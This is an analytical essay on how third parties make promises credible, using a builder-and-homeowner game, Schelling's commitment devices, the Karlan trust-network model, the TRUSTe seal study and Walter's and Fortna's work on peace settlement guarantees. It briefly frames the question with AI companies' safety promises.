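# Third-party guarantees when the guarantor has no leverage over the party it guarantees

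## Promises, commitment problems and third parties

In a third-party guarantee, someone outside a bargain makes one side's promise easier for the other side to believe. For example, a state may guarantee a ceasefire between two armies, or a parent may co-sign a tenant's lease. The promisor is the party whose promise is in question, and the beneficiary is the party that receives the promise and suffers if the promisor breaks it. The third party owes nothing under the original bargain, and its contribution can range from forcing the promisor to perform to merely telling people that the promisor did not. Guarantees are usually thought to work because the third party can penalize a promisor that breaks its promise. It is much less obvious what a third party adds when it cannot do that.

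Companies that build advanced AI systems make public promises about how they will test and restrain those systems. Most of the people a broken promise would harm have no contract with the company and cannot see what happens inside it. Outside assessors, some of whom work within the companies, have begun to vouch for these promises, but they have no evident power to penalise a company that breaks them.

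### The promise as a two-move game

A homeowner needs a new roof, and a builder promises to do the work if she pays him $15,000 first. Labour and materials will cost him $10,000, and a sound roof is worth $25,000 to her. Suppose for now that she can't turn to the courts, the licensing board or the neighbours. If he disappears with the money, her only recourse is never to hire him again, and he loses later repairs that would have earned him $4,000.

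The homeowner moves first and decides whether to rely on the promise, which here means whether to pay. If she pays, the builder then decides whether to perform. In thousands of dollars, measured against the position in which she keeps her money and her old roof, the outcomes are these:

| What happens | Homeowner | Builder |
|---|---|---|
| She does not pay | 0 | 0 |
| She pays and he does the work | +10 | +5 |
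| She pays and he walks away | −15 | +11 |

The builder's 11 is the 15 he receives minus the 4 he loses in later work. The difference between this and the 5 he would get by keeping his promise consists of a gain and a loss. The promisor's gain from breaking its word is *g*, here the 10 of labour and materials the builder doesn't have to buy. The promisor's loss in future dealings with the beneficiary is *v*, here 4. Breaking the promise therefore gives the builder 5 + 10 − 4 = 11.

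Game theorists solve such a game by backward induction, which means starting from the last move and working back. Slantchev (2014), in *National Security Strategy*, teaches this as the way to find out which threats and promises are credible. At the last move the builder already has the money, and he walks away because that gives him 11 rather than 5. The homeowner can foresee this, so she knows that paying would leave her with −15 rather than +10, and she keeps her money. Both end up with nothing, although both would have preferred that she pay and he do the work.

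This is a commitment problem, in which both sides would gain from a promise that the promisor would later prefer to break. A promise is credible if keeping it will be in the promisor's own interest when the time comes. For the builder, that requires *v* to exceed *g*, but *v* is 4 and *g* is 10, so his bare promise falls short by 6 and is not credible. Neither the price of the roof nor its value to the homeowner affects this comparison, so a better bargain for her does not make his promise more credible.

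The builder's freedom to cheat hurts him too, because it costs him a job worth $5,000. Dixit (2009) makes the general point that fear of cheating may keep people from entering contracts at all, so that both sides miss out on the gains. Greif (2000), in *The fundamental problem of exchange*, argues that mutually beneficial exchange requires, among other things, that people be able to commit to their obligations, and that how a society's institutions deal with this problem determines how efficient its exchange is and who gets what from it.

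The same problem arises in politics, with higher stakes. Wantchekon (2000), in *Credible Power-Sharing Agreements*, considers a majority party that promises before an election to share power with a minority afterwards. The majority may cooperate until the vote, then become repressive as soon as it controls the army and police. A minority that foresees this may start a civil war first or try to secede. The majority would also suffer in the war, but it has no simple way to dissuade the minority.

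### Why sincerity does not solve it

The builder may fully intend to lay the roof on the day he shakes hands. But he decides whether to lay it after he has been paid, when the promise has already got him what he wanted. Myerson (2009) argues in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict* that if a promise is valuable to the person making it only because it influences someone else's action, there is no general reason to expect that person to want to keep it once the action has been taken.

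In *The Strategy of Conflict*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1980) gives the example of a kidnapper who has lost his nerve and would like to let his prisoner go, but fears that the prisoner will identify him. The prisoner would gladly promise silence, but even a sincere promise would not help, because both men know that the prisoner would have no reason to keep quiet once he was free. Schelling suggests that the prisoner confess to something for which the kidnapper could blackmail him or, if he has nothing to confess, do such a thing in the kidnapper's presence.

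Some people keep promises even at a loss to themselves. Let *q* be the probability that the builder is one of them. Paying then gives the homeowner 10 with probability *q* and −15 otherwise, so it is worthwhile on average if *q* is above 60 per cent. Trust in the builder's character can therefore be enough to justify paying. But the promise itself does not raise *q*, because an honest builder and a crook would both make it, so the homeowner needs other evidence that the builder is honest.

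There is also evidence that people do not decide whether to trust by this kind of calculation. The paper *Trust Versus Rationality* argues that they base the decision less on gain and loss than on morality, etiquette and social obligation. In experiments described in Harvard Magazine's *Games of Trust and Betrayal*, Bohnet and Zeckhauser had about a thousand subjects play a game much like the one above, in which the first player takes a safe option or trusts a second player, who can reward the trust or betray it. Bohnet contends that taking a risk on another person is very different from taking one on the weather. If so, the probability people require before trusting a builder may differ from the 60 per cent that would justify a bet on rain. These are good reasons not to use the game to predict what two neighbours will do, but they carry less weight when the promisor is a government or a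 company, because the people who felt the obligation may have left by the time it falls due.

### How a promisor can bind itself

Schelling's book, first published in 1960, is still the usual starting point for explaining how anyone escapes this position. He approached promises by way of threats. A threat, in his sense, is a declaration that you will do something you would plainly prefer not to do if the occasion arose. Telling a trespasser that you will shoot is a threat, whereas telling him that you will call the police is only a warning, because you would want to call them anyway. He has reason to believe the threat only if you have arranged matters so that you would have to carry it out.

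Promises pose the same problem and have the same solution. Before the other side moves, the promisor visibly and irreversibly makes some of its own later options worse. Suppose the builder could attach a loss of 7 to walking away. His payoff from cheating would drop from 11 to 4, less than the 5 he earns by working, so the homeowner would pay and he would get the job. The builder gains from agreeing to the penalty, and he never incurs it because he does the work. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, had already stated this paradox: "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself."

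His favourite legal illustration is a corporation's right to be sued. Nobody wants to be sued, but a firm that no one could sue would find it hard to borrow money or sign a contract, so the "right" is the power to make a promise. The example also shows how a promise differs from other ways of committing oneself, because the beneficiary controls it and can either insist on performance or release the promisor.

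Where no court is available, the parties can work on *v*. Schelling observes that many agreements are enforceable only because cheating would destroy future opportunities worth more than the momentary gain. Myerson shows what those opportunities must look like. Two players meet in a prisoner's dilemma. Each gets 30 if both are friendly and 20 if both are aggressive, while a player who is aggressive towards a friendly partner gets 50 and leaves the partner with nothing. If they play it twice, a promise to be friendly in the second round in return for friendliness in the first is not credible, because each player does better by being aggressive in the last round, whatever happened in the first. The promise becomes credible if the second round is a different game, in which mutual friendliness gives each player 50, mutual aggression gives each 20, and neither gains by departing alone from whichever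 pattern they have settled into. Cheating in the first round then gains a player 20 but loses 30 in the second, where the player gets 20 instead of 50. A second meeting therefore makes the promise credible only if there is a good relationship to lose and a bad one that both sides would really fall into.

A promise can also be divided into stages. Schelling imagines two people who each agree to give a million dollars to the Red Cross if the other does. Neither dares give the whole sum first, but either will risk a small instalment to test the other. The roofing job can be divided in the same way. If the homeowner pays in five stages of 3, each for 2 of labour and materials, then at the last stage the builder would gain 2 by leaving but lose 4 in later work, so he stays. He also stays at every earlier stage, because leaving would lose him the profit on the remaining stages as well. The same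 *v* is therefore large enough to support each stage, though it was too small to support the whole promise. Many promises cannot be divided, however, such as the prisoner's promise to keep silent about his kidnapper.

### What a third party can do

When *v* is too small and the promise cannot be divided, the parties can turn to a third party. Schelling notes that enforcement depends on at least two things: an authority able to punish or coerce, and a way to tell when punishment is called for. His example was disarmament, where even a guaranteed punishment would be useless against violations that no one could detect. One body may detect breaches while another punishes them, and a third party may also help without doing either. In all, a third party can do four things: punish a breach, inform others of it, compensate the victim, or hold something the promisor values.

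Punishment directly changes the builder's payoff. If a licensing board is certain to fine him more than 6 for walking away, he does the work. The penalty need not involve force. Schelling quotes a nineteenth-century history of India on the Bhats and Charans, revered bards who guaranteed agreements between chiefs and even agreements with the government. If a chief broke his word, the guarantor gashed his own limbs with a dagger, and if that failed he might stab himself through the heart or behead his own child. The disgrace, and the fear of bearing the guilt for the bard's blood, led most defaulters to comply. The bards had no ordinary power over a chief, but they could still punish him severely for breaking an agreement.

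Information works less directly. In Schelling's example, we prove the truth about our health by calling on a reputable doctor, and about our costs by showing books that a reputable firm has audited. The homeowner will notice if she has no roof, but she may need an inspector to tell her about rotten battens under the tiles. The effect of the inspector's report on the builder's behavior depends on who hears it and how they respond. If other customers read it and take away business worth another 7, his total loss is 11 and cheating no longer pays, but if they ignore it, his incentives don't change.

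Compensation changes the beneficiary's payoffs. Suppose that an insurer refunds the homeowner's payment of 15 if the builder absconds. Her worst outcome is now 0, so she may as well pay. The builder still gets 11 by absconding and only 5 by keeping his promise, so he walks away and the insurer bears the loss. Compensation can therefore get a beneficiary to rely on a promise that is no more credible than before. To change the promisor's behaviour as well, the insurer must recover the money from him or charge him in advance for the risk.

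An old remedy, Schelling writes, is for two people who do not trust each other to find a third whom they both trust and let him hold the stakes. If that person holds the homeowner's 15 until the roof is on, a builder who walks away gets none of it and still loses the later repairs, so he ends up with −4 instead of the 5 he would get by finishing. Hostages served the same purpose between kings, but a king who sent his daughter to an enemy's court might be unable to convince the enemy that he was fond of her. In Wantchekon's model, the soldiers and resources that rival parties put into a joint army before an election act as hostages. A party keeps to the agreement if its agreed share of power is worth at least as much as its chance of seizing everything, minus the damage the jointly controlled forces would do to it if it tried.

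The term "intermediary" covers three kinds of third party, which differ in what they undertake to do. A guarantor takes responsibility for the promisor's performance, either by enforcing it or by paying if the promisor fails to perform. A verifier checks and reports whether the promisor is keeping the promise, but does not undertake to enforce it. A mediator helps the two sides communicate and reach an agreement, but need not check or enforce anything afterwards.

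Mediators can achieve a surprising amount with words alone. Myerson describes two people with rival claims to an asset worth, say, 99, who each lose 1 if they fight over it. They ask a mutual friend to decide, and he tosses a coin. The loser expects the winner to claim the asset, so she gives way, because contesting it would bring her −1 instead of 0. The friend has no need to enforce his decision, but only because neither person gains by departing from it when they expect the other to follow it. The builder with the money in his account gains 6 by breaking his promise, and a mediator's advice doesn't change that gain.

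A third party has incentives of its own. Schelling's example is a house buyer who bets an outsider $5,000 that he will not pay more than $16,000, hoping to hold the seller to that price. The seller can then offer the outsider a modest sum to cancel the bet. A builder who owes a fine of 7 can try the same thing. If the board will let him off for 3, he keeps 8 of his 11, and he again does better by walking away. Schelling thought that specialised institutions might resist such offers if their whole business rested on a reputation for never renegotiating. Relying on the state raises the same problem because, as Myerson points out, one must then ask what commits the officials to punishing those who break contracts and no one else. As with the builder's promise, one must ask whether whoever threatens to punish him will want to do so when the time comes.

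## What leverage is and why a guarantor seems to need it

Before the builder walks away with the homeowner's money, he has to consider how much the licensing board could make him lose and how likely it is to do so. A third party's leverage is *q* times *c*, where *c* is the cost it can impose on the promisor for a breach and *q* is the chance that it will impose that cost once it has proof. (From here on, *q* is this chance of punishment, no longer the chance that the builder is honest.) If the board can fine him 20, in thousands of dollars, and fines half of the proven offenders, its leverage is 10.

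Theorists of military deterrence reason in much the same way. *Deterrence and Perception* looks at the harm an opponent can inflict and the perceived probability that he will inflict it, and warns that deterrence can go wrong if the two sides hold different beliefs about either. Leverage therefore depends on the promisor's own estimate. A board that has privately decided to fine every offender gains no leverage until builders learn of it. A heavier penalty does not always give more leverage. If the board could also ban a builder from the trade, which would cost him 60, but would do so to only one offender in twenty, the ban would give it leverage of just 3.

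### When leverage is enough

The board also needs proof. Let *p* be the chance that someone proves the breach to the third party. A promisor who breaks its word gains *g*, loses *v* in future dealings with the beneficiary, and loses *c* with probability *p* times *q*. The promise is credible if the expected losses are at least as large as the gain:

*v* + *pqc* ≥ *g*

The builder's *g* is 10 and his *v* is 4, so the third party has to supply an expected loss of at least 6.

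| Chance of proof (*p*) | Chance of punishment (*q*) | Cost imposed (*c*) | *v* + *pqc* | Credible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 20 | 9 | No |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 20 | 12 | Yes |
| 1 | 0.2 | 20 | 8 | No |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 4 | No |

With leverage of 10, the board deters the builder once the chance of proof reaches 60 per cent, but with leverage of 4 it can't deter him even if proof is certain. If *c* is zero, *pc* is zero whatever the value of *p*. A third party that films every hour of the work but can do nothing to the builder therefore leaves him still 6 short of being deterred.

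This last result assumes that the homeowner can see a breach herself. If the fault is hidden under the tiles, the builder loses her later business only if she finds out, so better detection makes even *v* a stronger deterrent. The inequality also assumes that the builder weighs average gains and losses. A more cautious builder would need somewhat less deterrence.

Access, authority, influence and standing can make a third party look impressive, and are easy to confuse with leverage. Access is the ability to see what the promisor is doing. An inspector with a key to the site may bring *p* close to 1 and still have no way of hurting the builder. Authority is a recognised right to decide. A board with a statutory power to fine has authority, but if it never uses the power, its *q* is zero. The builder's old master may have influence and talk him into finishing the job, but if he fails to persuade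 him, the builder faces no penalty. A retired judge may have good standing, in that the whole town believes what he says, and still be unable to cost the builder a dollar.

Any of these can become leverage. If the builder would hate to lose his old master's regard, and the master would withdraw it, that loss is part of *c*. Whether a third party has leverage depends on what it would make the promisor lose for breaking the promise.

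### Why the guarantor may not punish

Punishing the builder also burdens the board, for example with a hearing, a lawyer and a quarrel with the builders' association. Suppose the board loses 3 this way. The game now has a third move, the board's decision whether to fine the builder, and backward induction starts there. By then the builder has gone, and fining him won't put a roof on the house. The board will fine him only if it would lose more than 3 by letting him off, perhaps in reputation. Otherwise *q* is zero, a builder who has worked this out can ignore the fine of 20, and the guarantor has a commitment problem of its own.

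An experiment in rural India suggests that much depends on who holds the power to punish. In *Network Centrality and Informal Institutions*, Breza, Chandrasekhar and Larreguy (2019) had people in 40 villages in Karnataka play a game for most of a day's farm wage. A sender and a receiver started with 60 rupees each. The experimenters tripled whatever the sender handed over, and the receiver decided how much to give back. In some rounds a third villager, chosen at random, watched. In others the third villager could also fine the receiver, paying 1 rupee for every 4 taken away. The players could see who the others were and would go on living in the same village.

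A third villager who cared only about the money in the game would never fine anyone, but senders acted as though some third villagers would matter. When the third villager could levy fines, senders handed over more if that person was well connected in the village (at the 75th percentile) than if they were poorly connected (at the 25th). The difference was about 21 per cent of the average transfer. Roughly three-fifths of it came from the power to fine, and the rest from being watched by a well-connected person.

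All the third villagers could impose the same fines, so the difference due to fining presumably depended on how likely they seemed to impose them. Breza and colleagues think fear of retaliation is the most plausible explanation. A receiver has more to lose by taking revenge on a well-connected neighbour than on an isolated one, so an isolated villager has more reason to fear imposing a fine. They allow that villagers' views about who was entitled to punish may also have played a part.

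Formal position did not have the same effect. Council members, headmasters and other local leaders did not detectably help as third parties, and neither did members of higher castes. This is decent but limited evidence that authority and good standing differ from leverage. The experiment measured how much senders would risk, which may not match how honestly receivers behaved. The researchers also could not assign people their place in the village network, so well-connected people may have differed in ways the surveys missed. The estimated effect of watching alone was also very imprecise without statistical controls.

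Defence in Depth, a blog on military affairs, points out that states that guarantee peace agreements have the same difficulty. They may be unwilling to risk their own soldiers, and failing to carry out one threat makes the next harder to believe. A guarantor needs its own reason to act. One reason is having to pay if the promisor defaults. *The value of guarantor monitoring*, a study of Chinese corporate bonds, argues that firms that have guaranteed a bond oversee its issuer because their own capital and reputation are at stake. Another reason is a relationship with the beneficiary that the guarantor does not want to lose.

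### The weakest tie sets the limit

In *Trust and Social Collateral*, Karlan, Mobius and colleagues (2009) work out how much a guarantor can add when the only penalty is the loss of a relationship. In their model, someone wants to borrow an asset, such as a car, and no court will make him return it. Each relationship has a value to the two people in it, from either friendship or future business. Anyone who fails to make a promised payment loses his relationship with the person he owed.

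Suppose the borrower and the lender have a relationship worth 2 and know nobody else. The lender can safely lend a car worth up to 2, because the borrower would not give up the relationship for anything less. Now add a common friend, whose relationship with the borrower is worth 3 and whose relationship with the lender is worth 4. The borrower promises that, if he keeps the car, he will pay 2 to the lender and 3 to the friend, and the friend promises to pass the 3 on to the lender. Nobody has promised to pay more than the relationship at risk is worth, so everyone would pay, and the lender can now lend a car worth 5.

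The friend has added 3, the smaller of 3 and 4. If her relationship with the lender had been worth only 1, she would have given it up rather than hand over 3, so she could have added only 1. In the inequality, the borrower's tie to the guarantor sets *c*, and the guarantor's tie to the lender keeps *q* from falling sharply by giving her a reason to act. In the model, *p* is 1 because everyone can see whether the car has come back.

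Longer chains work the same way. Karlan and colleagues retell the story of a Norwegian shipowner whose ship was stuck in an Amsterdam yard. The yard wanted £200,000 in cash before it would release the ship, and he stood to lose at least £20,000 if it stayed there over the weekend. He telephoned a banker at Hambros in London, who telexed a bank in Amsterdam and asked it to pay the yard at once. The Amsterdam bank had no connection with the shipowner, but it could hold the London banker responsible, and the banker could presumably recover the money from the shipowner. If either relationship had been worth much less, the ship would probably have stayed in the yard.

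The guarantor also needs a tie to the lender, though the reason is less obvious. Suppose the car is worth 10, and the borrower has a devoted cousin who has never met the lender. The borrower promises to pay the cousin 11 if he keeps the car, so under that promise he would lose 1 by keeping it. But the cousin gets nothing if the car goes back, so the two can agree to keep it, sell it and take 5 each, and the lender has no leverage over the cousin to prevent this. Karlan and colleagues rule out arrangements that invite such side deals, because in them nobody "monitors the monitor".

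Once they have done so, the amount that a lender can safely lend, however many people are involved, is the largest amount that could flow from the borrower to the lender if each relationship were a pipe whose capacity is its value. Mathematicians call this the maximum flow. Separate chains add up, and each contributes the value of its weakest tie. If one common friend has ties worth 3 and 4 and another has ties worth 2 and 1, they contribute 3 and 1, so the borrower can borrow 4 from someone he doesn't know. Chains that share a tie are together limited by its value, so ten guarantors who can reach the lender only through the same banker cannot together contribute more than the value of the banker's tie to the lender.

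The proof relies on a theorem from the 1950s that the maximum flow equals the capacity of the minimum cut, which is the set of pipes with the smallest total capacity whose removal separates borrower from lender. If the car is worth more than that, everybody on the borrower's side of the cut can join in stealing it. As a group they gain the car and lose only the relationships across the cut, which are worth less. If the car is worth no more than the maximum flow, the flow determines how much each person should promise to whom. Those in the middle pass on exactly what they receive, so they have nothing to share in a side deal.

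The same reasoning explains why a much-admired guarantor may be nearly useless. The homeowner has known the retired judge all her life, and their friendship is worth 12 to each of them. He offers to vouch for the builder, but he has met the builder only a few times and their relationship is worth 1. The builder already stands to lose 4 in later work for the homeowner, and the judge's guarantee adds the smaller of 12 and 1. The total is 5, less than the 10 the builder would gain by walking away. It would still be 5 if the homeowner admired the judge ten times as much. She would do better with the timber merchant who supplies the builder on credit. If the merchant's relationship with the builder is worth 9 and with the homeowner 7, the merchant's guarantee adds 7. The total is then 11, which is more than the builder would gain by walking away, so the roof gets built.

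The judge might be fond enough of the homeowner to cover her loss himself. He could then recover only 1 from the builder, who would still walk away.

Karlan and colleagues looked for the weakest-tie pattern in two poor settlements in Lima, using 2005 survey data on 299 households. Nearly half had borrowed from people they knew during the previous twelve months, borrowing about $23 on average. The researchers measured the strength of a tie by the time two people spent together. One more path of strong ties to a potential lender raised the probability of borrowing from that person by a factor of 2.7, a path of medium ties raised it by a factor of 1.44, and weak ties made no clear difference. Paths through a common friend counted for nearly as much as direct ties. When the two ties on such a path differed in strength, the stronger one had no detectable additional effect.

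The findings fit the model well but do not prove it. The estimates for paths of mixed strength are too imprecise to rule out a moderate effect. As Karlan and colleagues acknowledge, people may also spend more time together because one has lent the other money.

### The argument that such a guarantee adds nothing

If a guarantor with a weak tie to the promisor adds little, a guarantor with no hold at all should add nothing. Set out in full, the argument has four premises:

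1. A guarantee is worth having only if it makes the promise credible.
2. A promise that was not credible becomes credible only if the promisor's incentives change.
3. A third party can change those incentives only through its own leverage over the promisor.
4. This guarantor has no leverage over this promisor.

Therefore this guarantor's guarantee adds nothing.

People who make this argument seldom state the first premise, but the conclusion does not follow without it. With all four premises, the argument is valid and matches the inequality, which reduces to *v* ≥ *g* when *c* is zero. Anyone who thinks such a guarantee can still be useful has to reject one of the premises, and there is a serious objection to each.

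A guarantee may be worth having even if it doesn't make the promise credible, because the guarantor may pay the victim if the promise is broken. If an insurer will refund the homeowner, the homeowner can hire the builder even though he is as free to cheat as before.

A third party with no leverage of its own can still change incentives if others punish on the basis of what it finds out. When customers or courts do this, their leverage replaces the third party's in the inequality, and the value of *p* matters again. Breza and colleagues describe a savings programme in which assigning someone merely to receive reports on a saver's progress raised total savings by 35 per cent, probably because savers cared what their neighbours would hear.

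The promisor may also give the guarantor leverage by pledging an asset, which is an objection to the claim that this guarantor has none. If the builder deposits 7 with the guarantor, to be forfeited if he walks away, the guarantor gains leverage it may not have had before. Karlan and colleagues leave such bonds out of their model by assuming that the borrower starts with no cash. That assumption is reasonable for a household in a Lima shantytown, but much less so for a large company.

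The remaining objection is to the premise that a promise becomes credible only if incentives change. The homeowner does not know how much the builder values her later work. His promise may have been credible all along, in which case she needs evidence of that rather than a new penalty for him. His acceptance of a third party gives her such evidence if builders who intend to cheat are more likely to refuse one.

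The guarantor's choice of whom to vouch for can also be evidence, as a lending experiment in the same Lima settlements suggests. In *Measuring Trust in Peruvian Shantytowns*, Karlan, Mobius and colleagues (2010) studied 128 loans, each with a local cosigner who was liable if the borrower did not repay. After the loans were made, a lottery released some cosigners from half of their liability. Borrowers and cosigners had already chosen each other, so any effect on repayment had to come from what happened afterwards. When the cosigner was a direct friend of the borrower, repayment was about 20 per cent higher if the cosigner remained fully liable. When the two were not direct friends, the lottery made no difference, and under full liability these borrowers repaid about as well as those whose cosigners were direct friends.

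Karlan and colleagues infer that a borrower's friends will cosign even if he is unreliable, because they can make him repay, while people who can't enforce repayment cosign only for borrowers they know to be honest. If that is right, a guarantee from someone without leverage can be good evidence about the borrower even though it doesn't change his incentives. The inference is tentative because the sample is small and the paper is a preliminary draft. It also depends on the cosigners having had money at stake, which gave them good reason to choose carefully. Someone who vouches for strangers at no risk has much less reason to do so.

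Such a person may even take a bribe. *Trust and Social Collateral*, by the same researchers, considers a weak job candidate who bribes a friend to recommend him. Suppose the job is worth 5 to him. A recommender whose relationship with the employer is worth 3 will take the bribe, and one whose relationship is worth 8 will not. An employer can therefore rely on a recommendation only if the recommender would lose more by misleading her than the candidate could pay.

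### How an empty guarantee can do harm

A beneficiary who believes that a guarantor is protecting her may stop taking her own precautions. A guarantee with nothing behind it could therefore do more harm than waste money, contrary to the argument above.

The homeowner may, for instance, rely on a promise she would otherwise have refused. As before, paying makes sense only if she thinks the builder is at least 60 per cent likely to be honest. Suppose that only half of the builders who ask for money in advance are honest, and that she knows this and doesn't pay. An impressive certificate then persuades her that 70 per cent of certified builders are honest, when in fact only half are. She pays, and on average she loses $2,500, because she has an even chance of gaining $10,000 or losing $15,000.

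An empty guarantee can also cause the promisor to break a promise that it would otherwise have kept. In the licensing board example, with leverage of 10, suppose the chance of proof is 0.8 only because the homeowner visits the site every day and takes photographs. The builder's expected loss from cheating is then 12, so he does the work. If a badge on his van convinces her that she needn't bother, and the chance of proof falls to 0.5, his expected loss falls to 9 and he walks away, even though the board's leverage hasn't changed.

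Website seals are a real example of a guarantee that dishonest promisors had reason to seek. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online 'Trust' Certifications*, studied TRUSTe, then the best-known issuer of seals meant to show that a website was trustworthy. Using data on website safety, he found that sites with its seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without one. The difference remained when he compared only complex commercial sites. On average, users would have done better to treat the seal as a warning than as a reason to hand over personal details.

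As Edelman explains in *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness*, users see a seal on dozens of sites that turn out to be legitimate, and a dubious site can then display the same seal to gain users' trust. The issuer could prevent this with strict rules, but these are hard to write and harder to enforce, and an issuer that earns a fee for each certificate and nothing for a rejection has little reason to try.

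TRUSTe (2006) rejected the findings, replying that on average 12 per cent of applicants failed to earn certification and that every certified site had to change its policies, practices or website first. Both claims could be true and Edelman could still be right, because turning away about one applicant in eight does not help much if the dubious sites are the keenest to apply. TRUSTe's better point was that its standards concerned consumer privacy, not safety in general, though a visitor who saw the word "trust" on a seal might easily have missed the distinction. Edelman's data cover which sites carried the seal but do not measure how far visitors relaxed because of it, so the size of the harm remains uncertain.

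A weak guarantor can make beneficiaries more cautious. In the Karnataka villages, senders handed over almost 5 rupees less, out of an average transfer of about 28, when the least connected third villagers could impose fines than when they only watched. Breza and colleagues did not establish why. Drawing on many earlier experiments, they suggest that an outside penalty can displace people's own inclination to treat each other fairly, and that a poorly connected punisher is too weak to make up for the loss.

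## Guarantors who enforce: peace settlements and security guarantees

If a guarantor's power to punish matters anywhere, it should matter in civil wars, where an army that misjudges its enemy may be destroyed. Walter (1997), in *The Critical Barrier to Civil War Settlement*, makes the best-known case that it does. Between 1940 and 1990, negotiation ended 55 per cent of wars between states but only 20 per cent of civil wars. Walter argues that the two sides in a civil war could often agree on terms but could not trust each other to keep them. They held serious talks in 17 of the 41 civil wars studied, and in nearly all of those they got at least as far as drafting a ceasefire. These talks count against the usual explanations, which are that the two sides hate each other too much or want things they cannot divide.

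### Why disarming is the hard part

States that make peace with each other keep their armies. If one cheats, the other can still fight, so neither risks very much by trying the agreement. After a civil war, though, the two sides have to share a country, and each must eventually send its fighters home or merge them into a common army. They must do this when there are no courts or police that both sides trust, and a side that has disarmed can neither punish a breach nor survive an attack.

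Disarmament makes the inequality *v* + *pqc* ≥ *g* harder to satisfy. The gain from cheating, *g*, rises because a disarmed enemy is easy to defeat, and *v* falls towards zero because that enemy can no longer retaliate. Whether the inequality holds then depends almost entirely on *pqc*, the term a third party can add.

Dividing the promise into stages made the roofing job safe, but it does not work here. Even if the two armies disarm gradually and in step, one of them eventually becomes too weak to defend itself, and an enemy that intends to cheat can wait until then. Walter remarks that a group may reject a disarmament plan that is 95 per cent free of risk. For example, if the group values a lasting settlement at 60, continued war at 40 and its own destruction at −1,000, the plan is worth 0.95 × 60 − 0.05 × 1,000, or 7. That is less than the 40 it assigns to war, so the group fights on.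 It would need to be about 98 per cent sure of surviving before it preferred the settlement.

In this theory, the solution is an outside state that protects both sides until a new government and a new army exist. The two sides will believe such a guarantor only if it has its own reason to care about the outcome, such as investments, an alliance or old colonial ties. It must also be strong enough to punish whichever side cheats, and willing to do so. Finally, it has to show its resolve in a costly way, for example by stationing soldiers where an attacker would run into them. The guarantor's interest keeps *q* above zero, its strength supplies *c*, and the soldiers make both visible to a side that is considering cheating.

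The list does not include neutrality. White Rhodesians thought Britain favoured them, and Walter suggests that this made them more willing to accept the 1979 settlement that turned Rhodesia into Zimbabwe. The opposing guerrillas signed only after Britain agreed to send 1,200 Commonwealth soldiers and keep them there until the new government took office. Some of these soldiers stayed with the guerrillas at their assembly camps. Robert Mugabe, a guerrilla leader, later called this "really vital" because it kept Rhodesian forces from attacking the camps. During earlier talks, he had said he would rather give his opponents every seat in parliament than let them keep the army.

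### Six guarantees and six settlements

To test the theory, Walter examined every civil war that ended between 1940 and 1990, counting only conflicts with at least a thousand battle deaths a year in which the government was a party and both sides put up effective resistance. A settlement counted as successful if the two sides negotiated it, if it left the opposition intact and if it ended the war for at least five years. A guarantee was any promise by an outside power, explicit or implied, to protect the two sides while they carried out the treaty. It was weak if it consisted only of a public promise to intervene, moderate if it came with at least 500 soldiers, and strong if it came with at least 10,000.

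| | Settlement lasted | One side won the war |
|---|---|---|
| Talks and an outside guarantee | 6 | 0 |
| Talks but no guarantee | 2 | 9 |
| No serious talks | 0 | 24 |

Every guaranteed agreement lasted, while nine of the eleven wars with talks but no guarantee ended in victory for one side. The two exceptions, Colombia in 1958 and Yemen in 1970, fit the theory rather well. The parties in both countries had no organised armies of their own to disband, so neither side had to go through a defenceless period.

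Other explanations did much less well. Ethnic divisions and the possibility of partitioning the country made little difference. Longer and deadlier wars were more likely to end in a settlement, but this pattern disappeared among the 17 wars with talks. Military stalemate still helped in those 17 wars, though less than a guarantee did. Mediation had no clear effect. Half of the successful settlements had no mediator, and Walter suspects that mediators get credit for guarantees their governments provide.

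These results are striking, but they come from only six cases. Even if guarantees worked only three times in five, six successes in a row would occur about one time in twenty. The perfect record is also partly a result of the coding. Walter explains in a footnote that a massive deployment of troops counted as a guarantee if it brought peace, which makes the success of strong guarantees partly true by definition. In Chad in 1979, three African states promised a neutral force that did not arrive on schedule, and the war soon resumed. Walter treats this as an agreement without a guarantee, but it could equally be called a guarantee that failed. The study also counts the Lebanese settlement of 1976 as a success, although historians usually date that civil war from 1975 to 1990.

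If Chad is counted as a failed guarantee and Lebanon as a failed settlement, guarantees succeeded in five of seven cases, and talks without a guarantee in two of ten. The difference is still large, but the evidence no longer supports the claim that a guarantee always works.

### Whether guarantors choose the easy cases

Guarantors may also offer help only where peace was already likely. Walter replies that the two sides would then have signed as soon as they settled their political differences, without worrying about who would protect them. But in most of the talks, security was the last and hardest subject. In 1985, the Ugandan government and its opponents agreed to share power and form a joint army. They asked four countries for peacekeepers, but two declined, and neither side carried out the agreement.

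This reply shows that the parties wanted guarantees, but not that the guarantees worked. Testing that requires comparing similar wars with and without outside help. *Does Peacekeeping Keep Peace?* (Fortna 2004) attempts this comparison for the years after 1944. Fighting resumed in 31 of 74 cases without peacekeepers (42 per cent) and in 16 of 41 cases with them (39 per cent), so at first sight peacekeepers made almost no difference.

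But peacekeepers seldom go where one side has won outright, and peace tends to last after such victories even without them. After the Cold War, among wars that ended with no clear winner, peace failed in 8 of 16 cases without United Nations peacekeepers and in 8 of 23 cases with them. Fortna also cites earlier research which found that the United Nations was more likely to intervene in wars with many deaths and less likely to intervene in countries with large armies. Peacekeepers thus seem to get harder cases than average, so the simple comparison understates what they achieve. When Fortna tried to control for each case's difficulty, she found that peacekeeping made an important contribution to keeping the peace.

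This answers the suspicion that peacekeepers choose easy cases fairly well, though statistical controls cannot capture everything peacekeepers know about a country before they agree to go. It gives less support to the idea that force is what matters. Most peacekeepers have the consent of both sides, and many may fight only in self-defence. War resumed after 2 of the 8 observer missions, whose members are typically unarmed, and after 6 of the 13 missions with a mandate to impose peace by force. These raw numbers do not prove that observers do better, because they are small and missions with a mandate to fight probably go to the worst wars. But they provide little evidence that peace depends on a third party's willingness to fight.

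### What guarantors promise and what they deliver

A guarantee can also fail before anyone tests it, because the guarantor never sends what it promised. In 1996, Pakistan brokered an accord in Afghanistan that called for an international commission to monitor the ceasefire. The commission was never set up, and the fighting continued.

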